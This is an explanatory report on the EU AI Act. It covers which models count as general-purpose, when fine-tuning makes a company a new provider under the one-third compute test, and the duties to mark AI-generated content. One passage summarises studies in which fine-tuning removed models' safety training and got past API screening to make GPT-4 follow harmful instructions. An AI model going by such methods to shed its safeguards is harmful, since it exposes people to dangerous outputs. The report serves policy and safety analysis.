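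Further training can bring out more abilities. Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, continued training Nano Banana Pro on its original kind of data, with a small share of vision tasks mixed in. The resulting model, Vision Banana, scored 69.9 for labelling street scenes, against 65.2 for SAM 3, a specialised model. Neither model had trained on that dataset. People preferred Vision Banana's pictures to the original model's 53.5% of the time, so the extra training had not made it worse at generating images. *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* (2026) describes an adapted text-to-video model that often matched or beat specialised models at estimating depth and picking out described objects. These experiments are good evidence that other developers can build varied products on such models, but weaker evidence of what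 the original models could do, because both were trained further before they were tested.

### Image companies and the code of practice

Some image companies appear to accept that the duties for general-purpose models apply to them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two image specialists, Black Forest Labs and Bria AI, among its signatories. Google and OpenAI have also signed, but they would have had to meet the duties for their language models anyway. Adobe, Midjourney and Stability AI are not on the list. Providers can show compliance in other ways, so a company's absence from the list does not mean that it considers its models narrow.

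Black Forest Labs makes FLUX.2-dev, which did badly in the tests by Di and colleagues. The company's signature is therefore better evidence that it takes the Commission's criterion seriously than that its models have a wide range of abilities. Bria AI, which advertises models trained on licensed images, evidently does not think licensing exempts them from the rules.

The European Commission also lists Black Forest Labs, the video company Synthesia and Getty Images as signatories of a separate code on marking AI-generated content. Signing that code has no bearing on whether a company's model is general-purpose.

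### Speech, translation and grammar

The Commission's clearest examples of narrow language tools are models that only transcribe speech and models that only read text aloud. Both examples meet the criterion, as they are trained with 10^24 FLOP, but the models only convert the user's words from speech to text or from text to speech.

The guidelines also include a text model trained with 10^22 FLOP that cannot competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission takes this lack of range as given, so the example does not help a provider whose small model might be capable. Some recent experiments give a rough idea of what to expect from models trained with about this much compute. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on English texts from 1700 to 1913. It has 7.24 billion parameters and processed about 140 billion tokens, or about 6 ×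 10^21 FLOP by the 6PD shortcut. They also tested Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

On easy school science questions, TypewriterLM got 43.3% right and Talkie 55.8%, where guessing would give about 25%. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, got 77.4%. On harder questions, TypewriterLM got only 27.9%. Training on old texts puts both models at a disadvantage on modern tests, so their scores probably understate how capable a model trained with 10^22 FLOP can be. A developer using recent text or distilling a larger model could do much better, and would need to test the resulting model before relying on the Commission's example.

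The Commission gives no example of a translation model, but its transcription example is a close match. A translation model trained from scratch on pairs of sentences can handle text on any subject, from recipes to patents, but all it does is translate. A tester could check this by typing a question in Portuguese, such as "Qual é a capital do Peru?" ("What is the capital of Peru?"). A narrow translator returns the question in English, while a model that answers "Lima" can do more than translate.

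The Commission does not appear to count each language a model handles as a separate task, since it treats transcription as one narrow set of tasks without considering how many languages the model transcribes. A provider of a translation model can reasonably expect the same treatment, although no court has confirmed it. The question arises because skill at translating English into French gives little reason to expect skill at translating it into Japanese, so a model covering 200 languages might seem to perform hundreds of distinct tasks.

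A grammar corrector is narrow for the same reason, as long as it only corrects grammar. It should return the sentence "Write a poem about rain" unchanged, because it contains no mistakes. Many writing assistants also shorten paragraphs, change the tone and draft replies to emails. Each added function weakens the case for calling the underlying model narrow, and a model that does all of these on request probably has the range of an ordinary language model.

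### A narrow subject is not a narrow task

Unlike a translation model, a model trained only on legal text is limited to one subject but may perform many tasks, such as summarising a judgment, drafting a lease, sorting complaints by type and answering a question about notice periods. The following table assumes that each model's training took 10^24 FLOP.

| Model | Subjects | Tasks | General-purpose? |
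|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | Any | Translating | No |
| Grammar corrector | Any | Correcting | No |
| Contract checker | Law | Finding missing clauses | No |
| Legal text model | Law | Summarising, drafting, sorting, answering | Probably, if it does them competently |
| Ordinary language model | Any | Many | Yes |

The main argument for classifying the legal text model as general-purpose is that Article 3(63) refers to a wide range of distinct tasks, not a wide range of subjects. The model's provider could reply that a model confined to law lacks "significant generality". The guidelines offer some support for this reply, because the European Commission's only example of an in-scope model treats training on "a broad range of natural language" as a further sign of generality, and a legal text model lacks that training. The April draft's example of a code-only model would also have helped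 the provider's case, but the Commission dropped it.

The reply is weaker than it looks because legal text covers so many subjects. Courts decide cases about leaking roofs, failed operations, shipping accidents and divorces, and judges explain the facts in ordinary prose. A large model trained on millions of judgments would learn a good deal about all of these. Medical text covers fewer subjects, but a model trained on it could still write letters, summarise notes and answer patients' questions.

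Developers also have a reason not to train on legal text alone. *LegalMidm* (2026), a paper on a Korean legal model, reports that including general text when further training an existing model improved its results on most legal tasks. Models built this way start with broad abilities and tend to keep them. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), researchers fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on German law. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 71.6 to 71.0, while its scores on school science questions rose by two or three points. *LegalOne* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on purely legal material unexpectedly improved a model's general reasoning, although the developers warn that small models have less room for both legal and general knowledge.

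All three teams began with a general model, so their results show little about a legal model trained from scratch. *Different Corpora, Different Skills* (2026) comes closer, on a tiny scale. It trained small language models from scratch on either the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* or an equally long mixture of dialogue, simple encyclopedia articles and speech to children. The models trained on the mixture were better at judging which sentences are grammatical, while those trained on the encyclopedia were often better at keeping track of changing facts in artificial puzzles. A restricted corpus therefore changed which skills were strong instead of weakening all of them equally, and a provider cannot predict from the subject of its training data what its model will be bad at.

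*Introducing talkie* describes a more demanding test of whether a model can move beyond its training data. Talkie's developers gave models trained on pre-1931 text a set of Python programming problems, with other Python functions as examples and 100 attempts per problem. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the models did far worse than equivalents trained on the web, and every correct answer was a single line or a small change to an example. In one, Talkie turned an encoding program into a decoding program by replacing a plus sign with a minus. This ability is real but very limited, and far short of competence at programming. Some later text may also have entered the training data, since Luo and colleagues note that Talkie can name the American president of 1936.

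Models trained from scratch on one subject will often fall outside the criterion because their training uses less than 10^23 FLOP. A 7-billion-parameter model has to process about 2.4 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. That is 44 times the size of TypewriterLM's whole corpus, which consists mostly of digitised books from Harvard's library. Few developers have that much legal or medical text, so for most of these models the question is whether they are general-purpose despite being below the threshold.

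Some medical models do not generate language. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) describes Comet, a family of models trained on the records of 118 million patients. Comet treats diagnoses, prescriptions and other events as tokens, and repeatedly predicts the next one to simulate a patient's future. Without training for specific predictions, it generally matched or beat models that had such training. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Mankowski, Ramsis and colleagues, 2026) presents a later model, trained on the same database, that also predicts deaths. Its scores on this task ranged from 0.821 to 0.942, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk.

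Hospitals could use Comet's predictions for many purposes, but the model only continues a patient's record. The closest example in the guidelines is the weather model, which the Commission treats as narrow even though farmers and airlines use its forecasts differently. Comet is therefore probably not a general-purpose model, though a language model trained on medical textbooks might be.

### Why pictures and not music?

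Song models that generate singing meet the criterion, as do text-to-image models. The Commission offers makers of song models an explicit exception for models that can only generate music from text prompts, but none for models that can only generate images from text prompts, even though that is also a single function.

Recital 99 makes this hard to defend, because it mentions audio alongside images and video. If varied output is enough to suggest that a model is general, the presumption should apply to a model that produces lullabies, film scores and techno as much as to one that produces watercolours and product shots.

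One possible reason to treat image and music generators differently is that pictures can carry exact information on almost any subject. A floor plan, a wiring diagram or a chart can be right or wrong, and an image model that draws a page of correct tax advice comes close to generating language. Music without words cannot carry such information, and in the Commission's song example the user supplies the words.

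The other is evidence that a model can do more than make finished works. Nano Banana 2 can count objects and pick them out of a scene, which is better evidence of generality than the variety of its pictures. Neither Wiedemer and colleagues nor Di and colleagues tested music generators, but a similar experiment would be easy to design. A tester could give a model a recording and ask it to return only the bass line, add a click on every beat or hum a melody buried in noise. If music generators did as well on such tests as Nano Banana 2 did on its own, the Commission would have little reason to favour them. If most image generators were more like FLUX.2-dev, the Commission would have good reason to extend the exception for song models to models that can only generate images.

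## When a fine-tuned application becomes a new general-purpose model

Most companies that build a logo maker or a legal assistant take a general model that someone else has built and train it further on logos or judgments. The original model already has a provider, but the company doing the extra training may become one too. Recital 97 of the AI Act allows for this, since it mentions fine-tuning general-purpose models "into new models", but the Act does not specify how much a model has to change to count as new.

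### The one-third criterion

A downstream modifier is someone other than the original provider who changes a general-purpose model. The European Commission's guidelines start from the principle that a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission cites the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its "original performance, purpose or type".

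The Commission then adds a test that companies can calculate. A modifier counts as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Like the 10^23 criterion, this test is only indicative. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the original figure and cannot estimate it, a fixed number takes its place:

| Original model | Threshold for the modification |
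|---|---|
| Compute known or possible to estimate | One third of that compute |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | One third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | One third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

Modifiers may need these fallbacks quite often, because the European Commission does not list training compute among the information that providers must give to companies building on their models. Using a fallback usually makes the test stricter. If the original model was trained with 10^24 FLOP, the true threshold is 3.3 × 10^23, ten times the fallback. The test becomes more lenient for a small model that is general-purpose despite being trained with only 10^22 FLOP, because the fallback is more than three times the compute used for the original training.

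The Commission made the threshold relative because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed number would catch modest changes to large models and miss drastic changes to small ones. The 6PD shortcut shows how the fraction avoids this. The number of parameters, P, is the same before and after fine-tuning, so it cancels out:

(6 × P × D_new) / (6 × P × D_original) = D_new / D_original

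For a dense language model in which the modifier updates every weight, the test is therefore whether the new training used more than a third as many tokens as the original. This treats large and small models equally, as the Commission intended, but not lightly and heavily trained ones. A company can add 1 trillion tokens to a model trained on 3 trillion before reaching the threshold, and 8 trillion to a model of the same size trained on 24 trillion.

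### A worked example

Suppose a start-up fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter language model on 100 million tokens of court judgments, roughly 75 million words. The original training took 10^24 FLOP. The fine-tuning takes:

6 × 7 × 10^9 × 10^8 = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP

This is about four millionths of the original compute. To cross the threshold, the start-up would need this many tokens:

(10^24 / 3) / (6 × 7 × 10^9) ≈ 8 × 10^12

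That is 8 trillion tokens, about 80,000 times as many as it used. A company fine-tuning on music, at the 50 tokens a second that YuE's first codebook uses, would need about 5,000 years of sound to reach 8 trillion. Repeated use of the same recordings counts, so 500 years of recordings used ten times each would be enough, but hardly any developer of a specialised tool would train on that much.

The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion. It calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking" because it expects companies to use more compute on modifications over time. Reinforcement learning could lead more modifications to meet the criterion, especially if the compute used to generate the model's practice answers counts. The Commission has not settled whether it does.

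### What the new provider owes

When a modifier becomes a provider, Recital 109 limits its obligations to the modification. According to the European Commission, the technical documentation has to cover only what changed, and the copyright policy and public summary have to cover only the data used in the modification. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative.

The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, so the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the extra duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how so large a modification will change the risk. It does not explain how the modifier could limit a safety evaluation to the modification. In practice, the modifier would have to test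 the whole model, because a dangerous ability may come from the old and new training together.

For a songwriter who wants to know whether a company used her recordings, the threshold matters more than the limited duties. A start-up could train the model in the example on 5 trillion tokens of songs and stay below the one-third threshold. In YuE's first codebook, that is more than 500 million three-minute tracks. Article 53 would not require the start-up to publish anything about those songs, and the original provider's summary would not mention them because that provider never used them.

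### Adapters, merging, distillation and APIs

The worked example assumes that the start-up updates every weight, but many developers use low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead. They freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted model uses:

W + B × A

B and A are thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, a full set of corrections to it holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter replaces these with two matrices, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many.

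Using an adapter reduces compute by less than it reduces the number of weights being trained, because every token still has to pass through the frozen model and the error signal has to pass back through it. The developer skips only calculating updates for the frozen weights, which is about a third of the usual work. Fine-tuning with an adapter on 100 million tokens therefore takes about 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP instead of 4.2 × 10^18. A developer might argue that only operations on the adapter's own weights "directly" contribute to updates, which would give a far lower figure, but the distinction is unlikely to matter because both figures are far below the threshold.

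It is harder to decide whether an adapter is part of the model, since developers often share it as a separate file. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, argue that it is, because it consists of trained parameters and cannot do anything without the model it belongs to. On their definition, the model does not include standing instructions, databases it consults or temperature settings (which control how randomly it picks tokens), so a company that changes only these has not modified the model, even if its product behaves very differently. They also point out that the Commission's guidelines do not clearly define "AI model", so it is uncertain what counts as modifying one.

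Merging shows a weakness in the compute test. A developer can merge two models of the same design, such as one fine-tuned for conversation and one fine-tuned for songs, by averaging their weights. This involves no training and takes a few operations per parameter, perhaps 2 × 10^10 in total for a 7-billion-parameter model. If the merged model could do what both of its parents could, its generality might have changed significantly. The Commission's principle could then make the developer a provider, even though merging used far less than a third of the original model's training compute. The guidelines also do not specify which parent is "the original model" if the two had different amounts of training.

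The European Commission asks providers checking for systemic risk to add up the compute used to produce all the weights they have merged or used as a starting point. It does not repeat this instruction for the ordinary compute count.

Whether distillation creates a new model depends on the student model's starting weights. A company that trains a student from random weights to imitate another company's model (the teacher) has developed a new model rather than modified the teacher. If the student is general-purpose, the company has the full set of duties for it rather than the limited set. If the student starts from existing weights, the company is modifying the model those weights came from, and the one-third test compares the compute used for the new training with the compute used to train that model. The teacher's training compute does not count in either case.

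Fine-tuning through an API makes it unclear who the modifier is. A customer uploads examples, and the original provider trains the model on its own chips and keeps the resulting weights. The European Commission says in a footnote that whether the provider or the customer is the modifier depends on the case, and that control over the weights may be an important factor. That factor favours treating the provider as the modifier, but the customer chose the data, and the provider may know little about it. If the customer is the modifier, it will struggle to apply the test, because it may not know how much compute was used to train the original model or to fine-tune it.

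| Technique | Compute for the modification | Likely provider of the resulting model |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning on a small dataset | Tiny share of the original | Original provider |
| Low-rank adapter | About two thirds of full fine-tuning | Original provider |
| Merging | Close to zero | Unclear if generality changes significantly |
| Distillation into a new model | No original to compare | Developer of the student, if it is general-purpose |
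| Fine-tuning through an API | Often unknown to the customer | Usually the original provider, which keeps the weights |

### Changes by the original provider

The one-third criterion never applies to the original provider. The European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities. Anything the provider or its contractor does to the model afterwards belongs to the same lifecycle and does not create a new model, even if the model is already on the market.

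Under the AI Office's April 2025 draft, a company that used more than a third of the original compute to change its own model would have had a new, distinct model, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. Orrick notes that the final guidelines apply the threshold only to downstream companies.

Companies can have different duties under the Act even when a customer might not be able to tell their products apart. Suppose the Lisbon company fine-tunes its own general model until it is good at little besides songs. The Commission considers it the same model, so the duties for general-purpose models continue, and the company must keep its documentation up to date. The Tallinn company, which trained an equally narrow model from scratch, has none of these duties. A start-up that fine-tunes the Lisbon company's general model on the same songs, using less than a third of the compute used to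 train it, also has none of these duties for its modification.

The Commission has a reasonable defence of the lifecycle rule. Developers constantly compress, merge and retrain their models, and it would be difficult to say when each one became a new model. The rule saves providers work, because they can update one set of documents instead of starting again with every release. It also stops a provider from shedding its duties by calling each version a different model.

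The classification is less clear if the Lisbon company pre-trains a broad model, specialises it in private and sells only the song version. Under the lifecycle rule, the company has had one general-purpose model all along. But under Article 3(63), the model that reaches the market must be capable of a wide range of tasks to count as general-purpose, and the song version may not be. The Commission cannot widen the Act's definition through guidelines, so the song version should fall outside it if the company can show that the other abilities are gone. That may be hard, since fine-tuned models tend to keep them.

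The lifecycle rule can also give the original provider more time, because the August 2027 deadline for models launched before August 2025 covers their entire lifecycle, including later changes. A modifier might not get the same extension. In *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), the law firm Clifford Chance concludes that the rules should apply to a third party that significantly changes such a model after 2 August 2025, but expects questions about how this will work in practice.

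### A song generator that starts as a language model

Music developers have a good reason to start from a language model, since it already knows how words are spelled, which ones rhyme and what a lyric means. Suppose a company takes a 7-billion-parameter language model and trains it on 1.79 trillion audio tokens, as many as YuE's developers used for their larger network. This takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Whether the modification meets the one-third criterion depends entirely on the starting model:

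| Starting model's training | Original compute (FLOP) | Threshold (FLOP) | Does the song training exceed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10^23 | 4.2 × 10^22 | Yes |
| 24 trillion tokens | 1.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^23 | No |
| Unknown, no systemic risk | Unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | Yes |

The songs and the amount of new training are the same in every row, and the finished generators might be equally good. The last two rows could even describe the same starting model, fine-tuned by two companies, only one of which knows the model's original training compute.

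Even when training exceeds the threshold, it may have made the model narrower. A network trained on 1.79 trillion tokens of almost nothing but songs can lose much of its ability to converse or write code, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. That loss would be a significant change in generality, so the Commission's principle seems to make the company the provider of a general-purpose model just as the model stops being one. The sensible reading is that the modified model must still meet the definition in Article 3(63), so if it can only produce songs, the company is not providing a general-purpose model.

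The guidelines do not state this explicitly. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, mentions that a modification may narrow a model enough to affect its status, but does not pursue the question.

The guidelines also do not settle how to apply the 10^23 FLOP criterion to the finished generator. Its training on songs falls below that level, but the language training behind its starting weights may be far above it. The better reading counts the earlier training, because it shaped the weights the company still uses. Otherwise, a company could briefly fine-tune a powerful language model and report only 10^18 FLOP of training compute.

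Modification can also turn a specialised model into a general-purpose one. If someone trained the Tallinn company's song model on web text until it could hold a conversation and write code, the result might be general-purpose. The Commission's section on modifiers would not apply, because it covers only changes to models that are already general-purpose. Whoever did the extra training would instead have developed a general-purpose model, and would be its provider under Article 3(3) if they put it on the market. Recital 109 might still limit that provider's duties to the web text, in which case nobody would have to describe the songs used to train the original model.

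Several companies may also modify the same model in turn. If three companies each use 20% of the original training compute, none exceeds the one-third threshold, but together they use 60%. The Commission does not say whether to add these amounts together, or whether the last company should treat the first model or the one it received as "the original model".

### What small fine-tunes can change

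The European Commission bases the one-third figure on an "expectation" that a modification of that size will bring a significant change. It cites no experiment showing that modifications of that size bring such a change or that smaller ones do not.

The available research suggests that much less compute than the Commission's threshold can be enough to change what a model can do. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues on ways to improve a model after its main training. Davidson and colleagues expressed each improvement as the increase in training compute that would have raised benchmark scores by the same amount. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase, and many more than a twentyfold one. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, which is less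 than a thirtieth of the Commission's threshold.

Some of the techniques behind those gains, such as better prompts and software that lets a model use a web browser, do not change the weights and would not make anyone a model provider, however much they helped. The figures also come from 2023 models. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's abilities change roughly in proportion to the compute used. The legal commentary Technology's Legal Edge also describes institutions whose fine-tuning, on datasets that were not particularly large, quickly had a material effect on the abilities of open-weight models, but it gives no measurements.

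Safeguards appear to be even easier to change. Williams and colleagues summarise several experiments:

- Two teams removed the safety training of openly available models at fairly low cost, and the models largely kept their abilities. One of the teams worked on Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B.
- Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through its API to act on harmful instructions. They got past OpenAI's defences, which included inspection of the training data and software that screened inputs and outputs.
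- Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets can weaken a model's safeguards by accident, in both open models and those available through an API.

The last result matters most for makers of specialised tools, because it can happen without bad intentions. A start-up that fine-tunes a general model on song lyrics might also make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests, and might never test for this because its website only uses the model to write songs.

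It is doubtful whether weaker safeguards would make the start-up a provider under the Commission's principle. If the original model has systemic risk, removing its safeguards could significantly change that risk. For other models, the start-up would become a provider only if it had changed the model's generality or capabilities. A model that stops refusing a request was often already able to answer it, so its capabilities may be much the same.

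This evidence also does not show that small fine-tunes make models broader or narrower. Gemma 3, for example, kept nearly all of its general knowledge after fine-tuning on German law. Compute may therefore be a better guide to changes in generality than to changes in particular abilities or safeguards, although nobody seems to have tested this on a music model.

### The burden on developers

The European Commission's answers to common questions should reassure companies that fine-tune models on a modest budget. The Commission says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute, and that the "vast majority" can build on existing models without excessive regulation. It adds that the duties of those who do become providers cover only the modification.

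That answer is simpler than the guidelines, which treat the compute figure as only an indication of a significant change. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, treats the significant change as the overriding test and reports that organisations find it hard to tell whether they have become providers. For now, a company far below the one-third threshold can reasonably rely on the Commission's answer, since the Commission also enforces these rules. It should be more careful if its own tests show that a modification that used little compute gave the model a wide range of new abilities.

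Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring the change in behaviour directly. A tester would score the original and modified models on the four cognitive abilities that Burden and colleagues use to judge generality, then add up the differences, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss:

d = |C_1 − M_1| + |C_2 − M_2| + |C_3 − M_3| + |C_4 − M_4|

C is the original model's score for each ability and M is the modified model's. If song training lowered three abilities from 4.0 to 3.0 and left the fourth at 4.0, d would be 3. Successive changes in the same direction add up, so a tester could track a model as several companies modify it in turn. The method would also catch a merged model that took almost no compute to make, if its scores changed enough.

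They also consider comparing the two models' answers to individual questions, with a measure called CAPA. It runs from −1 to 1 and corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models agree 80% of the time and chance would produce 50%, the result is 0.6. This measure detects narrower changes but depends heavily on the choice of questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the ability scores for general-purpose models, because a model that has only improved at a few tasks should not count as new. They regard setting a threshold for either measure as a policy decision and do not propose one. Both methods require more resources than a compute estimate, and both would need adapting for a model that generates songs.

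Sun and colleagues describe a proposal by Hacker and Holweg to sort modifications by type instead. Standing instructions, connected databases and minor fine-tuning would count as insubstantial, while major fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from feedback and the removal of safeguards would count as substantial. This would cover the low-compute changes to safeguards that the compute test misses. Sun and colleagues object that someone still has to decide when fine-tuning is major.

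The case for regulating more modifiers is that they can undo what the original provider did to comply. The case against is largely that there are too many of them. Williams and colleagues cite more than 900,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, many of them apparently modified versions of others, and more than 18,000 organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service by late 2023. Many modifiers are individuals or small companies that could not afford extensive tests, and those who fine-tune through an API cannot inspect the model properly.

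Williams and colleagues therefore focus mainly on the original developers. Regulators could require them to test how easily others can make their models dangerous, to monitor fine-tuning through their APIs, or to run extra checks on customers who want to use more than, say, 10% of the original compute. These measures work poorly for open models, because the developer cannot supervise people who have downloaded the weights. Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance for everyone and add duties for downstream developers only where those developers could still raise risks to an unacceptable level. They also acknowledge that verified cases of concrete harm from modified models are "surprisingly scarce".

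### Becoming the provider of a modified system

A company that isn't a model provider can still become the provider of a high-risk AI system, even if it does no training. Article 25 of the AI Act makes a company the provider, regardless of how much compute it uses, if it substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

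CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a company that licenses a general chat assistant and makes it into a recruiting tool by prompting it to rank job applicants by their CVs. Although the company changes none of the weights, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

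The same could happen with a specialised tool. A grammar corrector is not high-risk when people use it to tidy their emails. If a company turned it into a product for grading school essays, the company would probably become the provider of a high-risk system, even if the underlying model were just as narrow. This is because the list of high-risk uses also covers assessing students.

| Change | Provider of a general-purpose model? | Provider of a high-risk system? |
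|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a general model on 100 million tokens for a song website | No, under the one-third criterion | No |
| Prompting a general assistant to rank job applicants | No | Yes |
| Selling a grammar corrector for grading essays | No | Probably |
| Adding more than a third of the original compute and releasing only the weights | Yes, if the model is still general-purpose | No |

For a system that is already high-risk, a substantial modification is a change that its provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the high-risk rules). The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its purpose. CERRE suggests that fine-tuning the model, adding tools, rewriting standing instructions or adjusting filters could all qualify, depending on their effect. A fine-tune of 10^18 FLOP that made a recruiting tool less accurate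 for older applicants might therefore count as a substantial modification of the system without being a significant change to the model.

CERRE describes a case in which university staff use a general assistant to draft exam questions and sample answers, then grade the students' work by hand. It is unclear whether this is close enough to assessing students to make the university the provider of a high-risk system. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on these rules.

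## Marking generated content: a duty on narrow and general tools alike

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. This is the main duty of a company that provides a finished generator, and it applies even if the company stays outside Chapter V by training its model only on songs or by fine-tuning someone else's model with little compute. The Lisbon and Tallinn companies both have this duty.

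The main official interpretation is the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The Commission approved the text on 20 July 2026. The Commission's download page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), describes the guidelines as adopted and offers them in 23 languages. The Commission last updated that page on 5 November, though formal adoption may have been on a different date. The page mentions no change to the July wording.

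### Which tools the duty covers

Article 50(2) applies to a tool that meets four conditions:

1. It is an AI system.
2. It can generate or manipulate synthetic content.
3. The content is audio, images, video or text.
4. None of the article's exceptions applies. These cover standard editing, changes that are not substantial, and some law enforcement uses.

None of these conditions concerns training compute or the range of tasks a model can perform. The European Commission states that the article may cover systems "designed with a narrow intended purpose to produce specific outputs", and gives a song as an example of generated content. Audio includes instrumental music, so tracks from an instrumental generator must be marked even if the generator does not meet the 10^23 criterion. A track that combines a real singer with a generated accompaniment also counts as synthetic.

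The marking duty has no equivalent of the one-third criterion. According to the guidelines, a company that modifies another provider's generative system, for example with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider of a new system. A start-up whose fine-tuning used four millionths of the original compute therefore has the full marking duty for its product.

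An open-source licence does not exempt a system from the marking duty either. A developer who publishes only the weights of a song-generating model does not have this duty, because a model alone is not a system. The Commission still encourages such developers to build marking into their models.

Some outputs fall outside the article altogether:

- playlists and recommendations, which only select existing content;
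- source code, including comments that form part of it;
- very short outputs, such as single words, image captions and icon-sized graphics;
- intermediate material in film, game or advertising production, as long as the final output carries a mark.

Music that a game composes as someone plays may also go unmarked if nobody records or shares it, marking it is not technically feasible, and the player knows that AI is making it.

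The Commission does not discuss tools that write MIDI files, which tell a synthesiser what notes to play. But it exempts the 3-D meshes from which software draws images, and a MIDI file has a similar role in music. If that comparison holds, and an ordinary synthesiser plays the file, the resulting recording may not need marking.

### Marks, detection and the four qualities

The provider must also give people who may encounter the content a way to detect the mark, with results they can understand. For example, a listener who suspects a song is AI-generated might upload it to a checking page and learn that it came from the Tallinn website.

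Article 50(5) requires this information "at the latest at the time of the first interaction or exposure". The Commission interprets first exposure as the moment when someone opens the detection tool to verify the content. This is generous to providers, because a listener who never checks may never find out that AI made the song. But it is hard to see how a machine-readable mark could inform people in any other way.

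The marks and the detection tool together must have four qualities:

| Quality | Meaning | Example for a song website |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | People can tell the system's output from other content | A listener understands the checker's answer |
| Reliability | Detection is accurate in normal conditions | The checker recognises a generated song and does not flag a human recording |
| Robustness | Detection survives common changes and deliberate attacks | The checker still works after compression or a change of pitch |
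| Interoperability | Different providers' tools work together | A listener does not have to try every company's checker |

Providers must meet these requirements as far as technically feasible, taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The Commission treats feasibility as objective, so a method can still be feasible even if a particular start-up cannot afford it. The state of the art means accepted good practice, which may be less advanced than experimental research.

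### Two layers of marking

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published on 10 June, sets out specific measures for meeting these requirements. Independent experts drafted it, and signing is voluntary. Because no single technique yet has all four qualities, signatories must use two layers of marking for audio, images, video and text in files such as PDFs.

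The first layer is digitally signed metadata, a record attached to the file which shows that AI generated or altered the content. The provider signs the record with a private cryptographic key, and anyone with the matching public key can check whether someone has changed it. IPTC, a news media standards body, points out that only C2PA, an industry standard for recording where content came from, currently meets the code's description. Metadata is easy to read, but a screenshot or a new recording produces a file without it.

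The second layer is a watermark, which is part of the content itself. One neural network marks a finished recording with a signal too faint to hear, and another detects the signal. Developers train the two networks together, distorting the marked recordings before detection so that the signal will survive compression and noise. An image watermark can work the same way, with tiny changes to the pixels. A generator can also add the watermark while making the song or picture, by altering the numbers it uses to produce the final sound or image.

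Plain text in a chat window cannot carry metadata and has no pixels to alter, so a text watermark has to affect the choice of words. In one common method, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves, and the division changes at every step. Software slightly raises the scores of one half before the model picks a token. A detector with the key then counts how many tokens come from the favoured half:

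z = (k − n/2) / (√n / 2)

Here n is the number of tokens and k is the number from the favoured half. In unmarked text, k should be close to n/2, and z is the number of standard deviations by which k exceeds n/2. Suppose the watermark raises the favoured share to 65%. In a 200-token text, k is 130 and z is about 4.2, which fewer than one in 10,000 unmarked texts would reach by chance. In a 20-token text, k is 13 and z is only about 1.3, which about one in eight unmarked texts would reach.

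The code exempts text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, from watermarking. A limerick generator therefore needs no text watermark, but a tool that writes complete song lyrics may need one. Watermarking can also be difficult for specialised text tools, because a standard contract clause leaves the model little choice of words and so little room to embed a watermark.

Signatories may also keep fingerprints (compact descriptions that software can match to altered copies) or logs of what their systems generate. Neither method is enough alone. But the code allows a single layer for some closed products, such as a car's navigation system, if nobody can easily export the output.

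### How well audio watermarks survive

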